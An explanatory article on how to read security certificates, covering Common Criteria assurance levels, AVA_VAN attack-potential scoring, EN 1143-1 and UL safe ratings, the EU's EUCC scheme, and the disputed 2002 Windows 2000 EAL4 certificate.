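# Security certification and the strongest attacker a certificate covers

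## What a security certificate promises

A security certificate is a public statement, by a body independent of the manufacturer, that a product has met a written set of security requirements. The product may be a smart card, a firewall, an operating system or a single chip. Governments and companies rely on certificates because many of them lack the knowledge or resources to judge a product's defences themselves and would rather not take the manufacturer's word for it.

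A security certificate means that the product should resist attackers up to some level of time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment. The strongest attacker within that level is the *covered attacker*. Some certificates state the level, some give a code from which a reader can work it out, and some leave the reader to infer it. The certificate does not cover attackers above that level, and they may well be able to break the product.

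### Who takes part, and what the buyer receives

The best-known scheme for information technology is based on the Common Criteria (2022), a standard to which government agencies from twelve countries contributed. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's web page *Common Criteria* describes who does what in Canada's national programme. The company that makes the product, called the developer, hires an evaluation laboratory to examine it. (European documents call the laboratory an ITSEF, for "information technology security evaluation facility".) A national certification body oversees the laboratory's technical work and publishes the result. Because the developer hires the laboratory, the certification body's review is the main outside check on the laboratory's verdict. The buyer, called the "risk owner" in the standard, usually takes no part in the work.

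The laboratory examines the *target of evaluation*, or TOE, which is the exact product, version and configuration that the certificate covers. The TOE can be only part of what the customer buys. The Common Criteria gives the examples of a chip's cryptographic co-processor without the rest of the chip, and a database application without its usual client software. The standard forbids presenting the evaluation of a part as the evaluation of the whole. In *Building Technical Attacks into Common Criteria Evaluations*, Boswell (2012), technical manager of an evaluation laboratory, made the same point when he described the scheme to smart-card researchers as a way of evaluating "(some of) a product's (or system's) security (features)".

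A second document, the *security target*, defines what the laboratory has to establish about the TOE. It lists the threats the product has to counter, the assumptions about its surroundings, and the security claims themselves. Persson (2024), in *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers*, describes it as the basis for agreement between developer and evaluator on the exact scope of the work. The evaluators first check on paper whether the listed threats would be countered if every protective measure did what the document claims. They then check whether the measures in the product actually do so, by testing it, reading its design, and sometimes inspecting the site where the developer builds it.

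Evaluators treat the assumptions differently. Typical assumptions are that the product stands in a room with restricted access, never connects to an untrusted network, or has administrators who do not act maliciously. Evaluators can object to an assumption that is unrealistic for the type of product, but otherwise they take it as true, and under the Common Criteria assumptions "are not tested in any way". If a product's security target assumes honest administrators, the laboratory has not examined whether the product withstands an attacker who bribes one.

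When the evaluation ends, the laboratory sends the certification body a report with a pass or fail verdict and the reasons for it. If the certification body agrees, the buyer gets three documents. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products*, a certificate must always come with the security target and a certification report, which covers the evaluation and the secure use of the product. The certificate is nearly useless for identifying the covered attacker without these two documents, which contain most of the information. None of the three is a guarantee, and the Centre disclaims any warranty or endorsement. It advises buyers to consider other factors too, including the vendor's reputation and country of origin.

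### Why the claim needs a limit on the attacker

Boswell described the evaluator's difficulty as "so many attacks, so little time". Researchers keep publishing new attacks, and laboratories have to fit them into the same evaluation, but the developer will pay for only so many weeks. A competent team that tries and fails to break in learns that its effort was not enough with the methods it used, but it learns rather little about whether twice the effort or an untried method would succeed.

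In the Common Criteria, to "counter" a threat can mean removing it or making the attack require more expertise or resources. The standard uses the term *residual vulnerability* for a weakness that a stronger attacker could exploit but the expected attacker could not. A certified product can therefore contain vulnerabilities that the laboratory knows about.

Safes make the same logic easier to see, because the attacker's budget consists of people, minutes and tools. The European standard for burglary resistance is EN 1143-1, which the Slovenian standards institute reprints in SIST's *Secure storage units* (2005). Testers attack a sample safe with tools, and the standard converts their effort into *resistance units*. Each tool carries two numbers. Its coefficient is the number of units that each minute of use is worth, and it is higher for tools whose noise, smoke or fumes would give a burglar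 away. Its basic value is a fixed charge for the trouble of obtaining the tool, carrying it to the site and knowing how to use it. For a single tool, then:

resistance units = minutes of use × coefficient + basic value

The score measures the burglar's total difficulty, and time is only one part of it. With a tool that has a coefficient of 1 and a basic value of 0, each minute of work adds one unit, so 80 units means 80 minutes. If a louder machine had a coefficient of 5 and a basic value of 30 (invented figures), ten minutes of work with it would also score 80 units.

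A grade II safe must withstand 80 units of attack before the testers gain complete access. Grade 0 requires 30 units, grade V requires 270, and grade X, the highest for safes, requires 1,350, which would take 22.5 hours with the most basic tool. Newer editions have replaced the 2005 text, but the safe manufacturer Wertheim still quotes 80 units for grade II.

Even a number this exact has limits. SIST notes that real burglaries are likely to take considerably longer than the test, and that the result depends on the testing team's skill. Tests with explosives and heavy diamond drills are separate and optional, so a plain grade V covers neither. The later edition, CEN's *Secure storage units* (2019), also has an explosive gas test that does not appear in the 2005 contents. A safe that passed only the older tests may resist gas well, but its grade is not evidence that it does.

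American safe ratings include the attacker's budget in their names. A TL-30 safe must survive thirty minutes of attack with tools, and according to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, the clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe. Under the scope of the underlying standard, UL 687, as reproduced by the catalogue Standards.ie, testers attack only the door and front face of a TL-30 safe. A buyer who wants the body tested as well needs class TL-30X6. The TL-30 rating therefore doesn't cover a burglar who attacks the back of the safe, much as a chip's certificate doesn't cover an attack on a part outside the TOE.

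American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes* describes the test for a lower-rated class of household safe. Two testers have ten minutes to break in, using tools including hammers of up to eight pounds and pry bars of up to five feet. The safe fails if they get past the lock or make an opening of six square inches. The test does not cover an attack that uses a ten-pound sledgehammer or lasts longer than ten minutes.

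### Strength and assurance

Suppose an expert team attacks one safe, a clumsy team attacks another of a different make, and both safes are rated at 80 units. The plates on their doors will be identical, but a buyer has better reason to trust the safe the experts attacked, because the clumsy team may have missed an easy way in.

The number on the plate is a claim about *strength*, meaning how strong an attacker the product resists. *Assurance* concerns how good the evidence for that claim is. The Common Criteria define assurance as "grounds for confidence" that the TOE meets its security requirements, and those grounds come from the activities already described, such as testing, study of the design and inspection of the developer's site. Strength and assurance can vary separately. A manufacturer may claim without evidence that its product resists intelligence services, while a laboratory may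 show rigorously that a cheap device resists little more than casual tampering.

The Common Criteria define seven packages of requirements, called *evaluation assurance levels* (EALs), and two levels can cover the same attacker but require different evidence. In the table that Persson reproduces from the standard, EAL6 and EAL7 include the same step of vulnerability analysis, which determines the attacker. EAL7 adds evidence, chiefly a more rigorous account of the design and deeper testing. EAL3 likewise adds evidence to EAL2 but covers the same attacker. From EAL3 up to EAL6, each higher level does bring a stronger attacker, which is presumably why readers still confuse the amount of evidence with the strength of the attacker.

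### Three ways of fixing the limit

One way to define the strongest attacker a certificate covers is to score the effort an attack requires. Evaluators look for ways to break the product, give each one points for the time, equipment and other resources it would take, and compare the totals with a threshold. EN 1143-1 does this for safes, and the Common Criteria do it for information technology under the name *attack potential*. Scoring lets evaluators compare a slow attack using simple tools with a quick one using expensive equipment. The method is limited by the quality of the points table and by the evaluators' ability to think of attacks.

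Other schemes list the protective mechanisms a product must contain, and only imply an attacker, namely whoever those mechanisms would normally stop. Some safes are rated in much this way. According to Safe and Vault Store's *Burglary Ratings*, a "B-rate" safe undergoes no attack test, and buyers should look at the lockwork and the hard plates instead. In information technology, the main example is FIPS 140, the American and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules. It is fairly easy to check whether a mechanism is present, and two laboratories will probably agree about it, but it is harder to tell how much effort it would take to defeat the mechanism.

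A security scheme can also start by describing the attacker, such as a lone amateur, a criminal group or a state intelligence service, and then set out the protection needed against each. RAND, an American research organisation, defines its security levels this way. Owners of valuable things tend to think in these terms already, so such a scheme is easy to use. Its weak point is the link between the description and the protection. A laboratory cannot test defences against a real hostile intelligence service, so the claim that they would hold rests heavily on expert judgement.

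Real schemes mix these methods. A grade IV safe under EN 1143-1 needs 180 resistance units, which is a score, and two locks of a set class, which is a prescription. It still helps to know which method supports the claim about the attacker, because the evidence to look for depends on the method.

### Questions to put to a certificate

A certificate covers a specific version of a product with specific settings. Red Hat tells its customers in *What is a Common Criteria Compliant System?* that a system is compliant only if it matches an evaluated and certified configuration. An administrator who turns on a feature that is off in that configuration is no longer running the certified product, even if the software is unchanged.

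The Common Criteria start from a list of threats and do not cover how the developer arrived at it, so a product can pass with a list that leaves out an attack a particular buyer fears. Under the standard, buyers should therefore compare the security problem described in the product's security target with their own, check that their premises and staff meet the target's conditions, and follow the developer's instructions when they install and run the product. If any of these requirements is not met, they cannot rely on the assurance.

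A security target may describe the attacker behind a threat. One example in the Common Criteria is a hacker with substantial expertise and standard equipment who is paid to copy confidential files remotely from a company network. Every term in that description is a limit, so an attacker with specialised equipment or physical access to the building would not fit it. Where the document has no such description, the reader has to work out the limit from the score or the required mechanisms.

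According to the Common Criteria, unknown errors will probably come to light once a product is in use. The developer can then repair the product or rewrite the security target so that the new flaw falls outside it. In either case, the old result may no longer hold, and keeping the assurance takes a new evaluation. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the latest international edition of the same text, repeats an older warning that an evaluation has meaning only for the properties the evaluators examined and the methods they used, and that an unsuitable method can make the result meaningless. Readers can find both the date and the method in the certification report.

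## Finding the attacker in a Common Criteria certificate

To identify the attacker a certificate covers, a reader has to combine a code such as "EAL4+" with the assumptions, threats and dates in the documents behind the certificate. The certification report is the best place to start because it touches on most of these. Under the European Union's scheme, the EUCC, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (European Commission, 2024) requires the report's executive summary to give the product version, any special configuration, the assumptions, a summary of the threats, and the AVA_VAN level. AVA_VAN is the Common Criteria requirement for vulnerability analysis, and its level determines how strong an attack the product must resist.

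### The order of reading

1. Start with the product's version and configuration, down to the patches, hardware and settings. Under the EUCC, a company may sell under the certificate only products "strictly identical" to the certified one, although the certificate can include an approved procedure for patches.
2. Read the assumptions about the environment next, since each of them removes some attackers altogether.
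3. Then read the threats in the security target, with any description of the attackers behind them. The developer may remove proprietary details from the published version, but the EUCC forbids it to cut threats or assumptions that readers need in order to understand the scope.
4. Look for a protection profile, which is a reusable set of security requirements for a category of products, such as payment terminals or electronic passports. A profile may describe the attackers its authors had in mind, and that description can be narrower than anything on the certificate itself.
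5. Note the EAL, which includes an AVA_VAN step by default.
6. Find the AVA_VAN step itself, and check whether a "+" after the EAL has raised it. The step gives the attack potential.
7. Finish with the date and the edition of the Common Criteria. Evaluators who finished in 2015 could not take account of an attack that researchers published in 2020. The edition matters because the names for attack potential have changed over the years, and EUCC laboratories may use the older version 3.1 until the end of 2027.

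The certificate covers only attackers who fall within all of these limits.

### From the EAL to the attack potential

The 2022 edition of the Common Criteria has five AVA_VAN steps. Its EAL descriptions give the attack potential for every step except the lowest.

| Step | Official name | Attack potential the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Vulnerability survey | None named in the description of EAL1 |
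| AVA_VAN.2 | Vulnerability analysis | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Focused vulnerability analysis | Enhanced-Basic |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Methodical vulnerability analysis | Moderate |
| AVA_VAN.5 | Advanced methodical vulnerability analysis | High |

At AVA_VAN.1, evaluators search public sources for known weaknesses and do some penetration testing. Since AVA_VAN.2 only covers attackers with Basic attack potential, a reader should not assume that AVA_VAN.1 covers stronger ones. Evaluators also see more of the product at higher levels. For AVA_VAN.2 they work from the specification, the design and the user guidance, and at EAL4, which includes AVA_VAN.3, they also use the implementation, such as source code. Evaluators do not have to test for attacks beyond the claimed attack potential, as the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) explains.

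The second table shows which step each EAL includes.

| Level | AVA_VAN step | Intended use, according to the standard |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | AVA_VAN.1 | Some confidence in correct operation, where threats are not serious |
| EAL2 | AVA_VAN.2 | Low to moderate assured security, for example in legacy systems |
| EAL3 | AVA_VAN.2 | Moderate assured security without substantial re-engineering |
| EAL4 | AVA_VAN.3 | Moderate to high assured security in ordinary commercial products |
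| EAL5 | AVA_VAN.4 | High assured security in a planned development |
| EAL6 | AVA_VAN.5 | Valuable assets in high-risk situations |
| EAL7 | AVA_VAN.5 | Extremely high-risk situations or very valuable assets |

EAL4 is for buyers who want "moderate to high" assured security, but its attack potential, Enhanced-Basic, is the second lowest of the four that the standard names. "Moderate to high" describes the buyer's confidence in the result and has no fixed relation to the attacker's strength.

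EAL6 and EAL7 cover the same attacker, but five requirements for evidence change between them. At EAL7, the developer has to add a formal specification, written in mathematical notation, and a formal presentation of the high-level design. It also needs a way to measure its development process. Testing extends down to the implementation, and the evaluators confirm all of the developer's test results instead of a selection.

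### What the plus sign adds

Developers can go beyond an EAL without moving to the next one by adding a requirement that the EAL lacks or replacing one of its requirements with a stronger version. The standard's term for this is *augmentation*. Developers must justify the addition, and they cannot remove a requirement and still claim the EAL.

Certificates and product lists often mark an augmented level with only a plus sign, as in "EAL4+", which hides what the developer added. Suppose a smart card is certified at EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5, and a competing product at plain EAL5. The smart card must resist attackers with High attack potential, while the competitor must resist attackers only up to Moderate, because EAL5 includes AVA_VAN.4. The EAL5 evaluators had a more rigorous description of the design to work from, but a buyer who ranks the products by EAL will wrongly conclude that the competitor's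 certificate covers the stronger attacker.

In other cases the plus doesn't change which attacker the certificate covers. One common addition is ALC_FLR, which sets requirements for how the developer handles flaws that people report after the sale. This is useful to a customer who expects to run the product for years, but an EAL4 certificate with ALC_FLR.3 covers the same attacker as a plain EAL4 certificate. Until the reader knows which requirement the plus stands for, it is safest to assume the AVA_VAN step in the table.

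### Certificates built on a fixed specification

Some certificates have no EAL. In a technical report accompanying the 2022 edition, ISO (2022) distinguishes two main approaches to evaluation, *attack-based* and *specification-based*. The tables above belong mainly to the attack-based approach, in which the claim is about an attack potential and the evaluators look for any attack within that potential that would work.

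In the specification-based approach, a protection profile defines in advance what a type of product must do, and it can also specify the checks that evaluators should carry out on each security function. The developer's security target must then conform exactly to the profile. According to atsec's *CC 2022 Transition* (2024), a set of slides from an evaluation laboratory, the target takes all its requirements from the profile or from an approved combination of profiles. The Common Criteria forbid the evaluation to go beyond that scope and forbid the developer to augment an EAL in a security target that claims exact conformance.

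Two firewalls that match the same profile get certificates with the same claim, even if one would hold out against a far stronger attacker than the other. The manufacturer of the stronger firewall cannot use that certificate to show the difference. The certificate establishes that the product has the functions in the profile and passed the checks. The attacker it covers is the one that the people who wrote the profile had in mind when they chose the threats and the AVA_VAN step, so the reader has to look in the profile to find it.

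A fixed list makes laboratories more consistent with each other, as other lists of required mechanisms do, but it helps less against an attack that its writers did not think of.

The absence of an EAL is a good clue to the approach, but not proof, because atsec notes that an attack-based evaluation can also use exact conformance. The 2022 edition also allows different parts of one product to have different assurance requirements, with a single global level for the whole. The attacker may therefore differ from one part to the next, so readers should check which part protects what matters to them.

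### European levels and recognition abroad

Under the EUCC regulation, in its consolidated text of January 2025, a certificate has the assurance level "substantial" if it covers AVA_VAN.1 or AVA_VAN.2, and "high" if it covers AVA_VAN.3, AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. The European Commission explains in the preamble that it chose AVA_VAN because its five steps correspond to the assurance levels in the regulation. The Cybersecurity Act, the scheme's legal basis, describes the attackers for each level in its own terms.

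The EUCC's "high" level covers attack potentials from Enhanced-Basic to High on the Common Criteria scale. A plain EAL4 product and a smart card with AVA_VAN.5 therefore both have "high" on their labels, although only the most demanding certificates cover attackers with High attack potential. The label must also show the AVA_VAN level, which buyers should use to compare products, and beside it a QR code that leads to the certification details.

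The regulation allows AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5 for two technical domains with shared evaluation methods: smart cards and similar devices, and hardware devices with security boxes. It also allows them where a listed protection profile includes those levels, as with certain systems that create electronic signatures on a server. For any other product, the certification body needs an exceptional justification, and the national authority must approve the evaluation method. An ordinary operating system or database will therefore rarely have a European certificate above AVA_VAN.3.

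Within the EU, the scheme has replaced the national Common Criteria schemes for the products it covers. The national schemes ceased to have effect at the end of February 2025, and laboratories had one more year to finish evaluations they had begun. A country outside the EU needs a mutual recognition agreement for the EU to recognise its certificates, and the agreement must specify which assurance levels it covers. The country must have an independent supervisory authority that can impose real penalties, an independent accreditation body, and a working procedure for handling vulnerabilities. For the level "high", it also needs a public certification authority equivalent to the European ones and a joint system in which certification bodies assess each other. An agreement could therefore cover a foreign certificate at AVA_VAN.2 but not one at AVA_VAN.3.

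A separate international agreement, the Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates, links the governments that publish the standard. In the scheme's early years, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003), governments mostly accepted each other's certificates only up to EAL4. That limit is more than twenty years old, so a buyer should check the current one before relying on a foreign certificate. Recognition affects whether an authority accepts a certificate, not which attacker the certificate covers.

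### Reading the Windows 2000 certificate

In October 2002, Microsoft (2002) announced that Windows 2000 had earned a certificate at EAL4, after what it called a "multiyear, multimillion-dollar commitment". The certificate was valid until September 2012 and is now archived, according to the sec-certs entry *Microsoft Windows 2000 Professional, Server, and Advanced Server with SP3 and Q326886*. It is still a good example to practise on, because the main report is public and specialists argued in detail about what the certificate meant.

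The first thing to check in a certificate is which version of the product it covers. According to the *Common Criteria Evaluation and Validation Scheme Validation Report* (2002) from NIAP, the American certification body, the evaluation covered Windows 2000 Professional, Server and Advanced Server, each with Service Pack 3 and one further patch, Q326886, on listed hardware with Intel-type processors. Such a list has to be read literally, since a fourth edition, Datacenter Server, was not certified even though Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* notes that it contained the same program files apart from a few device drivers. The evaluators also left out some functions of the certified editions. According to Redmond Channel Partner, these included e-mail services, web applications, the firewall functions and Terminal Services, which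 let people work on a Windows machine remotely.

The assumptions rule out many more attackers. NIAP describes the expected surroundings as "a relatively benign environment". The assumptions are that everyone with an account has clearance for the type of information on the system, though not necessarily for every file, and that administrators are competent and honest. They also include controlled premises for the machines, separate protection for the communication lines, and a single management for the whole network. That last assumption excludes a machine on the open internet. However, NIAP warns that ordinary users may try to get around the security controls.

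The protection profile is the most useful document for identifying the threats a certificate covers. Microsoft claimed conformance to the Controlled Access Protection Profile (CAPP), which the US National Security Agency issued in 1999. *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (Jarvis, 2004) traces CAPP's requirements to a 1985 American defence standard. CAPP is meant to protect a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" against inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security. It expressly excludes determined attempts by hostile and well-funded attackers, and it does not fully address threats from malicious developers or administrators.

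Elsewhere CAPP describes its environment as having a "moderate" level of risk, which sounds much more reassuring. Jonathan Shapiro, then a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the word unfortunate. In a mailing-list reply, *Windows 2000 declared secure* (Shapiro, 2002), he attributed it to "grade inflation" among Common Criteria specialists. He thought they feared that people would see assurance as impossibly difficult.

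The product was evaluated at EAL4+. The plus stands for ALC_FLR.3, which covers the handling of reported flaws and doesn't change the strongest attacker covered. The report contains no AVA_VAN level because the evaluators used version 2.1 of the Common Criteria, from 1999, in which the vulnerability requirement had another name. The evaluation method of the time, which Jarvis quotes, required an EAL4 product to resist attackers with "low attack potential". Using the 2022 table would wrongly give "Enhanced-Basic", a term from a different scale.

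According to the report, the evaluators ran Microsoft's whole automated test suite on five set-ups, from a stand-alone workstation to a domain controller (the server that manages accounts for a network), and added their own tests where they found gaps. The section on testing covers whether the security functions work but describes no attempted break-ins, so a reader cannot tell from it which attacks the team tried.

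Taken together, the documents show that the strongest attacker the certificate covers is an ordinary user with low attack potential who casually tries to exceed his permissions on a Windows 2000 machine. The machine must be patched, correctly configured, and kept on controlled premises, on a network that honest administrators run.

### The dispute over EAL4

Few people who heard the news in 2002 would have had that user in mind. The mailing-list discussion that Shapiro joined had the subject line "Windows 2000 declared secure", which is the usual misreading. People take the EAL for a score out of seven and assume that a four means respectable security against attackers in general.

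Shapiro attacked this reading in a widely circulated article, *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, arguing that a buyer can learn nothing from an EAL without knowing the requirements behind it. A customer who needs a program that paints the screen black, he wrote, has no use for one that very reliably paints it red, even if it has a certificate. Based on CAPP's requirements, he advised users to keep the machine off the internet, not to run e-mail, and to install only software whose developer they trust completely. He conceded that CAPP was the most complete operating-system profile available, and that commercial Unix-family systems, in which he included Linux, met no better requirements.

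Shapiro's other complaint was about the evaluation level, EAL4. He compared an EAL4 evaluation to an audit in which the accountant checks that all the paperwork is present but never checks the figures. He claimed that evaluators at this level do not have to look at the software at all.

Jarvis showed that this last claim was wrong. At EAL4, the evaluation method required evaluators to study some of the code, and to keep sampling if what they saw worried them. They also had to judge whether the design was sound, run their own tests and visit the development site. But the evaluators chose the size of the sample, and Jarvis cites an estimate of 60 million lines of code for Windows 2000, so they may well have read only a small part of it.

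Jarvis hardly disagreed about the protection profile. He accepted that CAPP was not enough for a system on the internet and asked who had ever said it was. His reply is fair to the standard, since CAPP states its limits openly, but less fair to the buyers. Microsoft told customers that the certificate mattered to everyone who used Windows 2000 and would help them make informed decisions, but its summary for them did not mention that the profile was meant for casual attempts to breach security.

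The best defence of the evaluation is Redmond Channel Partner's more modest argument that the certificate showed Windows 2000 to be "securable", meaning that an administrator who followed the published guides could set it up in a configuration that an independent laboratory had examined. Few customers could have tested the security functions themselves, and the guides were useful even to companies that did not need a certified system. This defence works for an office network under one management, but not for a machine on the internet, because the evaluation assumed that the machine would not be connected to it.

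Shapiro overreached in the opposite direction when he wrote that a government certificate now confirmed how inadequate Windows security was. An evaluation against weak attackers is no evidence that a product fails against strong ones. Other evidence may show that it does, and Shapiro believed there was plenty. He was also developing a rival system, EROS, which he expected to reach EAL7, though by his own argument a buyer could have learned nothing from that rating alone.

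Complaints about the scheme continued. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), a product-certification director at the security company Symantec said his firm was "just going through the motions", and the research director of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said the results did not justify the cost. Shapiro, by then one of the scheme's best-known critics, told the magazine that the scheme itself was sound.

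## Scoring the effort an attack needs

The words Basic, Moderate and High in a Common Criteria certificate stand for ranges of points. Evaluators score each attack that works against the product, add up the points and look up the total in a table. The general method is in an annex to the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (CEM, 2022), which accompanies the Common Criteria. Smartcards have their own table, with different points and ranges, so readers need to know which table a score came from. If the easiest successful attack on a product scores 27, the product passes AVA_VAN.5 under the general table but fails it under the smartcard table.

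### The general table

The CEM scores an attack on five factors. Elapsed time is the total time an attacker needs to find a weakness, develop an attack and carry it out. Expertise is general technical skill, while knowledge of the product is information about the product's design. Window of opportunity is the access an attacker needs, measured in time and in samples of the product. Equipment includes software as well as hardware.

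| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to two weeks 2; up to a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for each further month up to six; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: the attack cannot happen |
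| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

The score is a plain sum:

attack potential = time + expertise + knowledge + opportunity + equipment

Some levels have narrower meanings than their names suggest. "Multiple experts" means experts in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography, so ten cryptographers count as "expert". Restricted information is what the developer shares under a non-disclosure agreement. Sensitive information stays within particular teams at the developer, and only a few individuals know critical information. Access is "difficult" if the attacker needs at least a month with the product or at least a hundred samples. Bespoke equipment is specially made, very expensive, or subject to controls on its sale.

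Evaluators may choose a value between two levels when a case falls near a boundary. For example, an attack that needs twenty samples can score between 1 and 4 for opportunity.

The CEM describes attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but the table has no row for motivation. This is because motivation is hard to quantify, since the value of an asset is subjective and only very high or very low motivation helps predict whether an attack will happen. Motivation still affects the score indirectly, because a determined attacker is likely to acquire more skill and better tools, which do score points.

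The CEM works through a simple case, a terminal that asks for a code of four to six digits. Users choose their own codes but may not repeat a digit or use a sequence such as 7654. In the worst case the user picks four digits, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 codes, less 14 rising and falling sequences, or 5,026. The terminal locks after six wrong attempts but resets its count every five minutes, so a patient attacker can try five codes every five minutes without triggering the lock. On average he needs 2,513 attempts, which take about 42 hours. A layman can do this with standard equipment and no knowledge of the design, and the CEM gives the attack 1 point. (That total works only if access counts as unlimited. The text calls it "easy", which would make the score 2.)

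The CEM then compares scores with the AVA_VAN steps:

| Score of a successful attack | Attack potential it requires | AVA_VAN steps the product can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | 1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five |

The terminal with the short codes fails at every step. A product fails if even one successful attack scores too low, however many other attacks it withstands. Evaluators must also consider combinations of weaknesses, because one weakness may make another easier to exploit, and the product can then deserve a lower rating than each weakness suggests on its own.

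The weights can produce odd results. If an attack takes a layman eight months with public information, ordinary tools and unlimited access, it scores 19 points, all for time. That score is rated Moderate, so a product open to the attack can pass AVA_VAN.3 but not AVA_VAN.4. The CEM says the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies.

People who write security targets and protection profiles can use the table in the other direction. They score each attack that the product must withstand and choose the AVA_VAN step that covers the highest score. They can also specify the individual factors, for instance by assuming expert attackers with specialised equipment. A buyer learns more from these factors than from a one-word rating, since a total of 20 can come mostly from the time an attack takes or mostly from inside knowledge.

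### What "Beyond High" means

"Beyond High" is a rating for attacks, not a grade above High for exceptional products. An attack with this rating scores at least 25 points, which is more than an attacker with High attack potential can manage. If every successful attack on a product is rated Beyond High, the product resists attackers with High attack potential, which is all that AVA_VAN.5 claims.

Another table in the CEM confirms this reading. It lists a product at AVA_VAN.5 as resisting attackers with "High" attack potential, and exploiting its residual vulnerabilities as requiring "Beyond High". The other named levels follow the same pattern. At AVA_VAN.4, for example, a product resists Moderate attackers, and exploiting its residual vulnerabilities requires High potential. The table also fills a gap in the EAL descriptions by listing AVA_VAN.1, like AVA_VAN.2, as resistant to Basic attackers.

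A product fails AVA_VAN.5 if an attack rated "High" succeeds against it. In the CEM's example, a developer claims AVA_VAN.5, but the evaluators break the product with an attack worth 21 points. An attacker with High potential could do the same, so the product resists only attackers with Moderate potential at most, and the claim fails.

An attacker who can mount attacks Beyond High is outside every AVA_VAN step.

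### The smartcard table

Under the EU's certification scheme, laboratories score attacks on smartcards with *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA released version 2 in February 2025 as a draft marked not yet binding. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which entered into force on 29 December 2025, added version 2 to the scheme's list of applicable documents. Certifications that began earlier may continue under the previous version. ENISA's web page for the document, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), now lists a final version 2 as applicable and shows no successor. The figures below come from the February draft.

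The main difference from the general table is that an attack gets two sets of points. *Identification* is inventing the attack and demonstrating it for the first time, and is supposed to end with a script of step-by-step instructions that someone else could follow. *Exploitation* is repeating the attack on another card using that script. The CEM mentions both activities but gives them a single score. Users of smartcards wanted separate scores because a card issuer's risk changes greatly once somebody publishes instructions.

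| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over a month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Multiple experts | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information | 0 | 0 |
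| | Restricted information | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive information | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical information | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+ information | 9 | Not practical |
| Access to samples | Under 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | Under 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Under 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | Over 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| Special test samples | Public or not needed | 0 | – |
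| | Restricted | 2 | – |
| | Sensitive | 5 | – |
| | Critical | 9 | – |

Time, samples and equipment mostly earn more points in exploitation than in identification. The document gives no reason for the weights, but the pattern makes sense from the issuer's point of view, because a long research project happens once, while a criminal has to repeat the exploitation for each new batch of cards.

ENISA also sets price ranges for equipment. A tool that costs up to 10,000 euros is standard, one between 10,000 and 200,000 euros is specialised, and anything more expensive is bespoke. These are purchase prices for each machine or workstation, new or refurbished, not the cost of the whole attack. On ENISA's list, a high-end graphics card is standard and a high-end laser workstation is specialised. A high-end focused ion beam, which can cut and add wires inside a chip, is bespoke. Price is the main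 guide, but the laboratory also has to consider whether an attacker could rent the machine and find someone able to operate it.

The smartcard bands carry the name of the attacker the product resists, while the general bands carry the name of the attacker who succeeds. "High" is therefore a pass at AVA_VAN.5 in one table and a failure in the other. The next table puts both on the same footing:

| The product resists attackers up to | Easiest successful attack, general table | Easiest successful attack, smartcard table |
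|---|---|---|
| No rated level | 0–9 | 0–15 |
| Basic | 10–13 | 16–20 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 14–19 | 21–24 |
| Moderate | 20–24 | 25–30 |
| High | 25 or more | 31 or more |

### A worked attack

In an invented example, a hardware specialist and a cryptographer attack a payment card by firing a laser at the chip while it encrypts data, then calculating the secret key from the errors. They need five weeks, some confidential design information and about twenty cards, because the laser ruins most of them. They write down the method, and another expert uses it to extract a key in two weeks with a similar laser and another twenty cards.

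| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over a month | 5 | Under a month | 6 |
| Expertise | Multiple experts | 7 | Expert | 4 |
| Knowledge | Sensitive | 4 | Public | 0 |
| Samples | Under 30 | 1 | Under 30 | 2 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | | 20 | | 16 |

Knowledge adds no points for exploitation because the script already contains whatever the second attacker needs to know. The total is 36, which is in the High band. Although the laboratory has broken the card, the card can still pass AVA_VAN.5 if no other successful attack scores below 31. The laser attack becomes a residual vulnerability.

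Small changes to the attack scenario can alter the verdict. If the design information leaked onto the internet, the attack would lose 4 points and score 32, which is still High. If instead the specialists found a simpler method that a proficient person could repeat within a day on fewer than ten cards, exploitation would score 3 for time, 2 for expertise and 4 for equipment, and the total would be 29. The card would then resist only Moderate attackers and fail AVA_VAN.5, even if the original research had been just as hard.

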